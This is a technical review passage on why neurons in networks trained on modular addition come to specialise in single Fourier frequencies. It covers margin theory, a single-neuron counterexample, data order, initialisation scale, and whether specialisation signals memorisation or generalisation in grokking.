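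### Which of the three questions an optimum can answer

The margin account explains precisely why a neuron should end with a single frequency, at least in wide two-layer squaring networks with the full table. The wave's exact shape depends on the activation function. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) compared hand-built networks and found that square-wave input weights gave higher accuracy than cosines with ReLU, while cosines did better with squaring. A square wave has only about 81% of its energy at its main frequency, so a ReLU neuron may still be well suited to the task even if its share is below 1. For sine activations, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs a high-margin network whose input weights are straight ramps that wrap around, because the activation produces the wave.

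An optimum can't determine which frequency a particular neuron gets. All frequencies are equivalent in modular addition, since relabelling the residues can turn one into another, and exchanging the frequencies of two groups of neurons leaves the margin unchanged. The assignment must therefore depend on something else, such as the random initial weights or the choice and order of the training pairs.

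The relation to overfitting is only partly settled, because the theorem assumes the complete table and so leaves no unseen pairs on which a network could fail. With fewer training pairs, a lookup table needs fewer neurons and has a wider margin on those pairs, while the margin of the theorem's Fourier network stays the same. For p = 113, direct calculation gives the lookup table the wider margin when the training set contains less than about 13% of the pairs. Below that point, a preference for wide margins could favour memorising over the Fourier solution.

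## Cases where single-frequency neurons do not form, and what else steers the outcome

The initial weights, the training dynamics and the optimum each explain why a typical neuron might specialise, but none of the proofs covers every neuron. The growth equations assume very small weights and a squaring activation, and the margin theorem requires at least 4(p−1) neurons. In August 2026 Gautam Neelakantan Memana proved that in the smallest possible network, a neuron can keep all its frequencies after training.

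### A single neuron that never specialises

Memana's paper, *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, answers an open problem that the AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote under the direction of the mathematician Lionel Levine. The problem is whether one ReLU neuron that is active at the start of training ends with a single frequency with probability one. The neuron has input weights u(a) and v(b) and output weights w(c), and it is active if u(a) + v(b) is positive for at least one pair (a, b). It trains by gradient flow on the complete addition table modulo a prime p, with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. Memana's answer is no for every p ≥ 5.

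The simplest counterexample is a neuron that dies. It starts with these weights:

- u(0) = v(0) = ε/2, and u and v equal −B at every other residue, with B larger than ε/2
- w(0) = −A, and w equals 0 for every other answer

The argument has four steps:

1. Only the pair (0, 0) activates the neuron, with activation s = ε. Every other pair has a negative sum, so the ReLU outputs zero and the pair contributes nothing to the gradient.
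2. The right answer to 0 + 0 is 0, but the neuron lowers that answer's logit. Training reduces the harm in two ways at once. It shrinks s, and it shrinks the gap g between w(0) and the other output weights.
3. The quantity g² − p·s²/(2(p−1)) stays constant throughout. If A² is larger than p·ε²/(2(p−1)), the activation s therefore reaches zero while g is still positive.
4. The neuron is now inactive on every pair. Its gradient is zero, and its weights never change again.

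With p = 113, ε = 0.1 and A = 1, the gap has shrunk only from 1 to 0.997 by the time the neuron dies. Each of the neuron's three weight lists then has one value at residue 0 and a single other value at all the rest, so its spectrum is flat, with 2/(p−1) of the energy at every frequency.

Random weights never have exactly this symmetric form, but any neuron whose starting weights are close enough to it dies in the same way, and its frozen weights still contain several frequencies. These starting points fill a small region, so Gaussian random weights have a probability above zero of falling into it.

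An appendix, which GPT-5.6 Sol drafted and Memana edited, adds an example of a neuron that stays active. The neuron starts with a large activation on (0, 0) and output weights that already favour the answer 0. Training increases both without limit, and the loss on that pair goes to zero. Growth in u(0) also raises the sums u(0) + v(b) for the other pairs in the same row. But 0 is the wrong answer for those pairs, so once a sum reaches zero, the gradient lowers v(b) just enough to keep the sum there. The neuron memorises one entry of the table and outputs nothing for the rest. In this example, every frequency's share approaches 2/(p−1) from every starting point in the region, not only symmetric ones.

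The dying neuron also occurs with a smoothed ReLU that is exactly zero for negative inputs, and with ordinary full-batch gradient descent, where one update can be enough to kill it. All the constructions need an activation function with an exact dead zone. The question is open for softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU that is positive everywhere, so every pair always contributes to the gradient. The proofs don't cover momentum, Adam or small-batch training.

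In all of these constructions, the neuron starts out active on exactly one pair, whereas a typical random neuron is active on about half of them. The probability of such a start is above zero, but by direct calculation it is below 10⁻⁶⁰ for a neuron with independent standard Gaussian input weights at p = 113. Other starting points may also fail to produce a single frequency, but the paper proves nothing about how often. It refutes the claim that training always produces a single frequency, and leaves open whether exceptions matter in practice.

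The dead zone also explains why the counterexample doesn't contradict the results of He and colleagues and of Tian. With a squaring activation, nearly every pair contributes to the gradient, and the products of different frequencies cancel over the complete table. They don't cancel for a ReLU neuron that is active on only one pair. So the task and gradient descent aren't enough to make a neuron specialise. It probably also has to respond to enough of the table. In the wider networks of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, every neuron ended with a single frequency.

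Dead neurons can distort a count of specialised neurons in a wide network. They do not affect the answers, and weight decay shrinks all their weights by the same factor, which leaves their spectrum unchanged. A score computed from weights would therefore count them as unspecialised for the rest of training.

### How pure the neurons are in 151 transformers

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers at *p* = 59, each with 512 ReLU neurons, on 80% of the pairs. They fixed the attention at ½ for every symbol, so each neuron's input is a function of *a* plus the same function of *b*. This is also true of the two-layer network of He and colleagues, but in the transformers all the neurons share an embedding.

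For most neurons, the strongest frequency accounted for more than 90% of the variance of the input to the ReLU. The team also checked whether each neuron had the same strongest frequency in its input and its output weights, leaving out neurons whose largest component was the constant term:

| Finding | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Input and output frequencies match in every neuron | 100 of 151 |
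| They differ in fewer than 10 neurons | 27 of 151 |
| They differ in 10 or more neurons | 24 of 151 |
| Output phase closely follows twice the input phase at every key frequency | 78 of the 100 |
| Phases are roughly evenly spread | 54 of the 100 |

The growth equations of He and colleagues don't predict lasting mismatches. In these equations α² − 2β² stays constant, so a frequency that grows large in one layer must also grow large in the other. The shared embedding may cause the mismatches, because a neuron that reads from it can't adjust its input waves on its own. Alternatively, the mismatched neurons may be so weak that training hardly shaped them, since the count includes weak and strong neurons alike.

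Some of the energy outside a neuron's main frequency is useful. In about 84% of neurons, the second-strongest frequency was twice the main one. When a and b are half a cycle apart at the main frequency k, their waves cancel and the neuron receives almost no input. At frequency 2k the same residues are a full cycle apart, so their waves reinforce each other. Yip and colleagues found that this second wave helps the network where the first one fails. A neuron with only one frequency would lack this correction, so a top-frequency share somewhat below 1 doesn't imply that training stopped early.

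He et al. found only odd multiples of the main frequency in the input weights of their two-layer ReLU network, so the doubled frequency is another way their theory doesn't carry over to a network with an embedding.

Most of the 151 models used three to five key frequencies, and across all the models these frequencies were spread roughly evenly over the possible values. The even spread fits the symmetry of the task, but it doesn't separate the effect of the initial weights from that of the data split, because each seed changed both.

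### The order of the training examples

Networks that train on small batches have another source of variation, the order of the examples. LeDoux trained two-layer transformers at p = 9,973 on 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of the table, in batches of 256. Four runs had identical initial weights and training pairs, and differed only in the order:

| Order | Test accuracy | Strongest frequency in the embedding |
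|---|---|---|
| Sorted by a modulo 99, then by a | 99.5% at epoch 487 | 101, from epoch 3 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% at epoch 659 | 2,205 from epoch 7, later overtaken by 3,234 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs | Almost flat spectrum |
| Sorted by the answer | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs | Almost flat spectrum until late in training |

LeDoux repeated the sorted order with other seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the choice of training pairs. Frequency 101 was the strongest for all six seeds, including one whose network stalled at 20–25% test accuracy. There are 4,986 frequencies, so this can't be a coincidence. Under this order, the initial weights do not determine the strongest frequency.

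The number 101 comes from the sorting rule. A wave of frequency 101 repeats every 98.7 residues, and the sorted list moves through a in steps of 99. So, by direct calculation, the values of a within one batch differ by only about 2% of a cycle at this frequency.

The order matters because each update changes the weights before the network sees the next batch. If batch B follows batch A, the gradient on B changes by approximately

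−η · H_B · ∇L_A

where η is the step size, ∇L_A is the gradient on A, and H_B describes the curvature of the loss on B. When the order changes every epoch, these extra terms point in varying directions and largely cancel. When the same batches follow each other every time, the terms recur and add up.

The effect of data order may be specific to scarce data. In a preliminary run at p = 97 with 26.5% of the table, networks generalised whether or not the order changed, and only about 20% faster when it was fixed. LeDoux also ran the reshuffled and answer-sorted versions at p = 9,973 on a single seed. Data order can't be the reason Nanda and colleagues' transformers differ between seeds, because each of their updates uses all the training pairs.

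The sorted order selects a strongest frequency but doesn't produce single-frequency units in the embedding. LeDoux measured the spectral entropy of each embedding column on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to a minimum of about 0.40, equivalent to an even spread over roughly 40 coefficients. The network reached 99.5% test accuracy even though each column mixed many frequencies. The MLP neurons could have been more specialised than the columns.

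### Architecture and the learning rule

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compares how strongly different networks concentrate their embeddings in a few frequencies after grokking addition modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy in a transformer, 74.7% in an MLP with GELU (a smooth alternative to ReLU) and 75.6% in an MLP with ReLU. By direct calculation, they would hold about 11% in a random embedding. The paper suggests that attention biases the network towards using fewer frequencies.

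This is weak evidence for an effect of attention. Each figure comes from a single network with seed 0. The transformer also used a different optimiser with much stronger weight decay, and Ding and colleagues found that stronger weight decay left fewer frequencies in the embeddings. One of the transformer's five "frequencies" is the constant term, so only four are waves. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a trainable embedding or more layers reduced the number of frequencies. Their comparison is better evidence that architecture matters, and it points to parts of the network other than attention.

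*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* includes an MLP that did not grok. Its spectral entropy fell during training, but its final Fourier alignment was only about 0.05. The paper attributes this to the architecture, saying that MLPs don't favour Fourier features. That can't be true of MLPs in general, since many of the networks with the purest frequencies are MLPs. The result still shows that training can concentrate a network's internal representation without producing Fourier features.

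Sager and colleagues isolated the effect of the learning rule much better. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons at p = 31, and compared runs that had the same initial weights and data split. In one version, they rescaled the first layer's gradients so that every neuron received a gradient of the same size, without changing its direction. Across five seeds, the mean top-frequency share was 0.884 with rescaling and 0.667 without it. How far neurons specialise therefore depends on the learning rule, even when the initial weights are the same.

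The ordinary networks in this experiment reached 99.8% test accuracy even though a third of the average neuron's energy lay outside its strongest frequency, so this architecture evidently does not need very pure neurons to solve the task. The average purity may be low partly because about 84 of the 256 neurons ended up nearly unused, with very small output weights, and neurons that fall out of use early have less opportunity to specialise. Training with equal gradients left no neuron unused.

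### The scale of the initial weights

Research on initialisation usually concerns the overall size of the weights, not which frequencies happen to be strong in them. In 2023 Ziming Liu and colleagues argued in *Omnigrok* that grokking results from starting with weights that are too large. In Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's summary, such a network fits its training data quickly, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the network generalises.

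Tanishq Kumar and colleagues later described grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the hidden neurons' weights barely change from their random starting values, and the network fits the data mainly by recombining the neurons' outputs. In rich training, the neurons learn features. A neuron in a fully lazy network would keep its initial mixture of frequencies, so its top-frequency share would stay near the random baseline even if the network reached perfect training accuracy. On this account, the scale of the weights helps determine whether and when neurons specialise, but does not favour any particular frequency.

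The lottery of He and colleagues assumes very small initial weights, so it may not describe networks that start from large ones.

Later experiments support parts of this picture. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* tracked the root-mean-square size of the weights in five configurations of width 512, including MLPs and transformers. This size started between 0.12 and 0.21, and all five configurations grokked when it had fallen to about 0.022. The paper interprets this as a threshold that depends on width. But each configuration was run only once, and the two transformers, which differed in weight decay, grokked at 0.025 and 0.016. A universal threshold would also be hard to reconcile with the networks that Power and colleagues and Gromov trained, which grokked without weight decay.

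The scale seems to matter less for how many neurons the trained network uses. When Sager and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 4 times a reference value, the effective share of neurons in use stayed between 0.586 and 0.613. That share doesn't measure how pure the neurons are, so the effect of scale on specialisation in trained networks is still largely untested.

Very small changes to the initial weights can also matter. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) describes a modular-addition network, trained to form compact modules, in which noise of size 10⁻⁶ in the starting weights noticeably changed the final connections between the second layer and the output, although the modules mostly stayed in the same positions. The paper conjectures that training has many branching points. In the equations of He and colleagues, however, such a small change could alter a neuron's frequency only if two frequencies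 were almost exactly tied.

### A design that would separate the causes

Most of these experiments vary either one factor or several at once. To separate the effects of initial weights, data split and data order, a researcher could draw ten of each and train a network on each of the 1,000 combinations. Yip and colleagues needed 11 to 12 minutes per network on one graphics card, so at that rate the experiment would take about 190 hours. Full-batch training has no data order to vary, so 100 runs would be enough.

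Researchers can also compare runs with the same initial weights neuron by neuron, because each neuron starts the same in every run. They can count how often a neuron ends with the same frequency when the split or the order changes. For a numerical outcome such as the top-frequency share, an analysis of variance estimates how much of the variation comes from each factor alone and how much from their combinations.

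The combinations can matter even if each factor seems decisive when studied alone. Suppose a neuron ends with these frequencies:

| | Split 1 | Split 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights A | 14 | 35 |
| Initial weights B | 35 | 14 |

The initial weights and the split predict the frequency only in combination, which is called an interaction. A researcher who used only split 1 would wrongly conclude that the initial weights alone determine the frequency, and one who used only weights A would wrongly attribute it to the split.

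No published study of modular addition appears to have used the full design. Ding and colleagues came closest, but they varied the MLP's initial weights and the data split together.

How much the initial weights matter would also depend on which outcome is measured. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) attributes only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of grokking time to the random initial weights. That figure is low partly because the comparison includes very different training settings. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trained five two-layer MLPs with identical settings, the same data split and full-batch updates, so only the initial weights should have differed. Four grokked, with delays from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and the fifth never did. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) also reports that individual seeds can flip between grokking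 and not grokking. None of these results concerns which frequency a neuron ends up with.

Crossed experiments have been done for other tasks. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained small transformers on geometric relations between 5,175 cities, then fine-tuned them on a new task. They took ten runs and combined each run's initial weights with every other run's data order. Good results came from particular combinations of weights and order. A run's original score did not predict how well its initial weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other initial weights.

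*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a weaker interaction in image generators. It ranked ten sets of initial weights by image quality under 15 combinations of data order and training noise. Agreement between the rankings was 0.41, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Some sets ranked in the top three under one combination and in the bottom three under another. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used five seeds for the initial weights and three for the data order, and found that the two had a similar influence on accuracy for unfamiliar inputs.

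If frequencies in modular addition depend on such combinations, a prediction from the initial weights would hold only for a particular data split and order. The lottery theorem of He and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes gradient flow on the complete table, which leaves no split or order to vary.

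## Whether specialised neurons signal overfitting or generalisation

Specialised neurons could signal either overfitting or generalisation to unseen pairs. On one view, a narrowly tuned neuron has fitted details of the training set, so a network full of such neurons has overfitted. On the other, single-frequency neurons implement the general rule in modular addition, while neurons that memorise respond to many frequencies.

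### Networks that represent single training examples

The best support for the first view comes from outside modular arithmetic. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained a toy network to compress each list of 10,000 numbers into two numbers and then reconstruct the list. Each of the 10,000 positions is a feature, a property that an input may or may not have. A feature is zero with probability 0.999, so about ten features are nonzero in a typical input. They varied the number of training examples and plotted each compressed example as a point in the plane.

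With few examples, the points formed a regular polygon with one corner per example, while the 10,000 features showed no clear pattern. The network had given each training example its own direction. With many examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the others. At intermediate numbers of examples, the test loss rose before it fell, an effect known as double descent. The paper proposes that overfitted networks treat single data points as features, whereas generalising networks use features that many inputs share.

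Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the experiment and found the same three regimes, although the shift to shared features came at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. The shift came when each feature appeared roughly ten times in the training set, and changing the strength of weight decay did not move it. Jermyn also repeated one data point five times in a set of 30,000, and the network represented that data point alongside four shared features, which shows that one network can represent both individual data points and shared features.

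Henighan and colleagues call their theory naive and expect it to be too simple. They also chose very sparse inputs because these show the effect in its most extreme form. The polygons are evidence about directions in the hidden space, not about individual neurons. With two hidden units and eight examples, both units help to represent nearly every example, so neither is tuned to just one.

In modular addition, the counterpart of a data-point feature would be a neuron that responds to a single input pair, like the one in Memana's proof. It has a flat spectrum and scores low on every Fourier measure, so it is the opposite of a single-frequency neuron. The first view applies to single-frequency neurons only if frequency tuning also helps a network memorise.

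### Training on wrong answers

A network can get a training example right by memorising the answer or by applying the rule, and training accuracy alone doesn't show which. Doshi and colleagues separated the two by replacing some training answers with random ones. The rule doesn't produce these random answers, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

Their main network has two layers, 500 neurons and a squaring activation. They trained it on half the table at p = 97 with 35% of the answers replaced, about 1,650 of 4,700 examples. Without weight decay or any other regularisation, it fitted nearly all the training examples, including the wrong ones, and also got nearly all the unseen pairs right. The neurons fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low.

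The team then deleted neurons from the trained network one at a time, either from the lowest IPR upwards or from the highest downwards:

| Deleted first | Accuracy on wrong training answers | Accuracy on correct training answers | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest IPR | Falls steadily | Stays high | Stays high |
| Highest IPR | Stays high | Falls | Falls |

Both orders remove the same number of neurons at each step, so the difference can't come from the network getting smaller. The neurons spread over many frequencies store the wrong answers, and the single-frequency neurons implement the rule. Accuracy on the correctly labelled training pairs fell together with accuracy on unseen pairs, which suggests that the network used the rule for the training pairs too, although it could have memorised them.

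Pure neurons are bad at storing exceptions partly because they can produce only a limited number of waves. If a squaring neuron has the same single frequency in all its weights, its activation combines nine terms: a constant and the sines and cosines of 2a, 2b, a+b and a−b at that frequency. Its output weights multiply these by a sine and a cosine in c, for a total of 18. With 48 frequencies, all the pure neurons together can adjust at most 864 coefficients, however wide the network is. That is about half the number of wrong answers this network memorised. Neurons that mix frequencies can produce many more combinations.

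With weight decay set to 5, which shrinks every weight by 5% per step at this learning rate, the network memorised only some of the wrong answers. At 15, it memorised none and reached 100% test accuracy. Its training accuracy levelled off near 65% because it gave the true answers to the mislabelled examples, and almost all the low-IPR neurons disappeared. At 20, the network first generalised, then lost what it had learned as its weights shrank towards zero.

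Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also shifted the neurons towards high IPR. Doshi and colleagues suggest this happens because several neurons usually share a frequency, so the network can still apply the rule when one is switched off, while memorised answers are more easily disrupted.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output by a learned factor, could also stop the network from memorising wrong answers, but it hardly changed the distribution of IPRs. Instead, the low-IPR neurons received small factors and so had little influence on the answer. A layer's average IPR can therefore be a poor guide to test performance, because it includes neurons that the network barely uses.

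In one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks, stronger weight decay again favoured periodic input weights and made the networks ignore the wrong answers. But with dropout, these networks mostly could neither generalise nor memorise everything, and batch normalisation didn't prevent memorisation. The link between high IPR and the rule seems to hold across architectures more consistently than the effects of particular regularisers.

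### The rule and the exceptions in one neuron

*Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows that memorisation and generalisation can share neurons. Liu and Lu trained two-layer ReLU networks with up to 4,097 neurons on half the table at p = 113, using cross-entropy loss. In their harshest setting, 80% of the training answers were wrong, so the network saw correct answers for only about a tenth of the table.

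They divided each neuron's weights into two parts:

1. Find the strongest frequency in the neuron's output weights.
2. Keep only this frequency in the output weights and in the input weights for a and b. These parts form one network.
3. Put everything else into a second network.

The first network had near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training answers were wrong, although memorisation heavily distorted the full network's answers. The second network still reproduced many of the wrong answers and contributed little on unseen pairs. So the full network had learned the rule, but memorisation kept this from showing in its answers.

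Picking the strongest frequency from random weights would not have this effect. In an untrained network, the phases of a neuron's three weight lists are unrelated, so the contributions to the right answer would largely cancel. In the trained networks, the output phase was close to the sum of the two input phases, as in Gromov's explicit solution.

Liu and Lu also tried to sort whole neurons into a generalising group and a memorising group without using frequencies. This improved test accuracy, but less than filtering the frequencies did. They conclude that the rule is distributed across the neurons and closely mixed with memorised answers within them. Doshi and colleagues found neurons that separated more cleanly, possibly because they used squaring, a squared-error loss or shorter training.

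In the networks of He and colleagues, the rule relied on the |x| half of ReLU but not the x half. After training, Liu and Lu replaced ReLU with its mirror image, which outputs −x for negative inputs and zero otherwise. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong training answers fell. The swap preserves the |x| half and reverses the sign of the x half, so the rule evidently relies on |x| here too. The memorised answers need both halves, and a squaring neuron has no counterpart to the x half in which to store such exceptions.

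A top-frequency share of, say, 60% therefore doesn't show whether a ReLU neuron is memorising or generalising, because its main wave may contribute to the rule while the other 40% of its energy fits particular examples.

Liu and Lu also found that as they widened the networks, test accuracy first fell and then rose again once the networks were large enough to fit every wrong answer. The extra capacity for memorising did not prevent the networks from learning the rule. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones, so stopping training early would not have been an easy way to avoid memorising the wrong answers.

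### Specialisation that starts while a network overfits

Finished networks support the second view, but partly specialised neurons can appear before a network generalises. He and colleagues trained their two-layer ReLU network at p = 23 on 75% of the pairs with weight decay, and describe three stages:

1. By about step 2,200, the network had memorised all its training pairs. The average IPR had already risen considerably, and a leading frequency was emerging in the neurons among smaller amounts of the others. On pairs that were unseen in either order, the network failed completely.
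2. Until about step 10,000, the leading frequency kept growing while weight decay reduced the rest. The test loss fell sharply.
3. The training loss was then close to zero, so weight decay was the main force left. The weights shrank and test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

At the end of the first stage, the neurons are a distorted version of the final ones. Because a quarter of the table is missing from the training set, the products of different frequencies no longer cancel exactly, and the leftover waves can fit the training pairs. So a rise in IPR is compatible with overfitting. The claim that weight decay then removes these waves is based mainly on how the loss, the IPR and the size of the weights change over time. Gromov's networks grokked without weight decay, so weight decay isn't the only way to reach the clean solution.

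The failure on unseen pairs is easy to miss because test accuracy was about 70% at that point, which came from test pairs whose reverse was in the training set. The network adds a neuron's input weights for a and b before applying the activation function, so (a, b) and (b, a) always produce the same output. A network that has memorised 5 + 9 therefore gets 9 + 5 right without having learned anything about addition.

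The 70% is almost exactly what mirroring alone would produce. Of the 529 pairs at p = 23, 506 consist of two different numbers. A test pair of this kind has its mirror in the training set with a probability of about 75%, while a pair such as (4, 4) is its own mirror and gets no help. The expected test accuracy is therefore

(506/529) · 0.75 ≈ 72%

if the network fails on everything else. About 37 of the 132 test pairs are new in both orders, and only these measure generalisation at this stage.

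Mirroring also explains an earlier dip in test accuracy. By about step 1,000, the network had learned the training pairs whose mirrors were also in the training set, since each of these effectively occurred twice. Meanwhile, accuracy had fallen to zero on both the remaining training pairs and the test set. The remaining training pairs are the mirrors of test pairs, so accuracy on both had to fall together. Once the network memorised these training pairs, test accuracy jumped too.

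Experimenters can avoid the problem by putting both orders of a pair on the same side of the split. Networks with separate input weights for a and b, like those of Doshi and colleagues and of Liu and Lu, don't automatically give the same answer for (a, b) and (b, a). Liu and Lu note that a network that shares these weights can't memorise two different wrong answers for the two orders.

### Restricted and excluded loss

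Test accuracy combines whatever a network has learned and whatever it has memorised. Nanda and colleagues measured the two separately in their p = 113 transformer, using the five key frequencies of the finished network. At many points in training, they transformed the logits into waves in a and b and computed two losses:

- The restricted loss keeps only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, plus a constant. It is low if these waves are enough to give the right answers.
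- The excluded loss removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else. The team measured it on the training pairs, where it is low if the network can manage without the key frequencies.

The second measure is based on the assumption that a memorising solution is spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them hardly affects it. The first 1,400 epochs are consistent with this. The training and excluded losses fell together while the restricted loss stayed high, so the network was fitting its data without the frequencies it would later use.

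Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training and test losses hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was replacing memorised answers with the rule. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the remaining memorisation. The Gini coefficients of the weight matrices also rose sharply in this period, long after the rule had begun to form.

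This differs from the two-layer network of He and colleagues, in which specialisation was well under way by the time the network had memorised its training data. The difference could come from the architecture or from the measure, since a matrix's Gini coefficient is not the average purity of its neurons. It could also come from the training set, because the products of different frequencies cancel much better with 75% of the table than with 30%.

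*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, a later study of one-layer transformers at p = 97, gives more precise timing. Its 29 networks all fitted their training data by step 250, but took between 6,500 and 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. On average, the restricted loss was halfway through its fall about 2,000 steps before a network reached 95%, and the excluded loss was halfway through its rise about 1,000 steps before. Three thousand steps before the networks reached 95%, their test accuracy was only 16%, but their excluded loss was already 4.8, slightly worse than the 4.57 of random guessing. The networks therefore depended on their key frequencies, even for the training pairs, long before they got most test answers right.

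### Why weight decay favours the rule, and when it doesn't

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) offers a reason why a network would give up memorised answers that already fit the training data. It compares two circuits (internal mechanisms that turn inputs into logits), one that memorises and one that generalises. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Cross-entropy rewards larger logits and weight decay penalises larger weights, so continued training moves weight from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

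On this account, grokking requires a generalising circuit that is more efficient than the memorising circuit but slower to learn. In a simple simulation, each circuit is a fixed lookup table with an adjustable strength. Test performance improved after a delay when both conditions were met. The generalising circuit never took over when it was less efficient, and there was no delay when it was as fast to learn as the memorising circuit. The simulation shows that these conditions are sufficient, but it contains no neurons or frequencies.

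In modular addition, a squaring neuron that mixes frequencies adds less to the average margin than a single-frequency neuron of the same size. Weight decay should therefore favour single-frequency neurons as long as the rule is the more efficient solution.

Whether memorising or learning the rule is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A network needs larger weights to memorise more training examples, while the rule already covers new examples without any increase. Below some critical dataset size, memorising is more efficient, which is consistent with a lookup table having a wider margin on small training sets. Varma and colleagues predict that this critical size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, although the strength can affect how long grokking takes.

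"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" confirmed two further predictions. When a network that had grokked was trained further on a much smaller dataset, its test accuracy collapsed, which the paper calls ungrokking. Near the critical dataset size, a network improved late but only to 83% test accuracy, apparently using a mixture of the memorising and generalising circuits. If memorising neurons are spread over many frequencies, ungrokking should also make the neurons less pure. Measuring this would be a good test of the second view, because ungrokking changes only the data and starts from neurons that have already specialised.

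Networks don't have to overfit before they generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half the table for modular division. For each size, they measured how long the network took to generalise and to fit a dataset of random answers that requires the same amount of information. Small networks generalised faster than they fitted the random answers, with no delay between fitting the training data and generalising, even when they had enough capacity to memorise all the answers.

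Larger networks memorised faster. The time to memorise, in epochs, was close to

12.07 · e^(11.1 f)

where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the dataset would fill. They estimate this capacity at about 0.785 bits per weight. A network that the data would half fill needs about 3,100 epochs, while one that they would fill to a tenth needs about 37. Consistent grokking began at sizes near the point where memorising became as fast as generalising, though with a systematic offset. The fitted curves also predicted that above a prime of about 168 no size would grok consistently, and at p = 197 and 199 none of the tested sizes showed a delay in all ten seeds.

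The partly specialised, overfitted stage that He and colleagues describe may therefore be specific to networks that memorise faster than they generalise. In a small transformer, purity and test accuracy could rise together. But the measured times can't fully separate memorisation from generalisation, because a network may memorise some examples while it learns the rule.

### Pure neurons in a poor network

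Even perfect purity in every neuron doesn't guarantee a good network. He and colleagues tested this by writing down the weights of 128 single-frequency neurons at p = 23 instead of training them. They kept the strength of the neurons fixed and varied how many of the 11 frequencies the network used and how widely the phases were spread:

| Frequencies in use | Phases spread over | Loss |
|---|---|---|
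| 1 | Full circle | 1.64 |
| 2 | Full circle | 0.60 |
| 4 | Full circle | 0.029 |
| 8 | Full circle | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 | Full circle | 7.41 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 11 | 80% of the circle | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 11 | 60% of the circle | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 11 | 40% of the circle | 0.0020 |
| 11 | 20% of the circle | 4.82 |

Every neuron in every row has a top-frequency share of 1, so these networks would all get the same result on any purity score. The differences between them come entirely from how their neurons complement each other.

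The loss of 1.64 for a single frequency reflects low confidence. The right answer gets the highest logit on every pair, but neighbouring answers get logits nearly as high, especially when a and b are about half a cycle apart and the neurons respond weakly.

Performance is worse when the phases cover only a fifth of the circle. The unwanted waves no longer cancel, and the loss is 4.82, compared with 3.14 for random guessing. A network can therefore have every frequency and only pure neurons, and still give wrong answers high probability.

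Networks do not always need to use all frequencies, as the p = 113 transformer shows. The table holds the number and strength of the neurons fixed, but a network with fewer frequencies can compensate with larger weights. Purity describes a single neuron, while test error depends on the combined effect of all of them.

### Correlation and intervention

In trained networks, purity and test accuracy often rise together. But weight decay or more training data can raise both, so the correlation alone doesn't show that purity improves accuracy. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* illustrates this problem for a related property, the effective rank of a weight matrix, which is roughly the number of independent directions the matrix uses.

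The study compares 29 transformers that grokked with seven that only memorised. Between step 4,000 and the end of training, the effective rank of the neurons' input weights fell by about 60% in the grokked networks and by 15–23% in the others. Six of the seven had weaker weight decay, which could explain part of the difference. The seventh had the same settings as the grokked networks, and its effective rank was about the same as theirs at matched steps before they generalised.

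The timing suggests that low rank doesn't cause generalisation. The steepest fall in rank came about 900 steps after a network reached 95% test accuracy, whether that happened early or late. The study then forced some matrices to have low rank from the start by writing each as a product of two thinner matrices. Writing a matrix as a product changes training even when it doesn't limit the rank, so the study used full-rank products as controls. Limiting the neurons' input weights to 32 directions, more than twice the 13 they need in the end, did not make grokking happen earlier. Limiting the rank of the embedding stopped 15 of 20 networks from grokking, while all five full-rank controls grokked.

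Low rank differs from purity. The study's two-layer networks spread their weights over most of the 48 frequencies, and each frequency requires several directions, so a layer of pure neurons can have nearly full rank. In these networks, effective rank fell by only about 10%, and only after they had generalised. The experiment is still a reason for caution about purity, because a property that accompanies generalisation may not help when an experimenter imposes it early.

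Several interventions act on purity or on the frequencies, and they favour the second view. Deleting neurons by IPR separated the rule from the wrong answers. Liu and Lu's frequency filter, applied after training, makes every neuron perfectly pure. It improved test accuracy even in networks trained without wrong answers. In the p = 113 transformer, Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of the 433 best-fitting neurons with their single-frequency approximations, which raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the parts of these approximations that depend on a + b lowered the loss by 77%.

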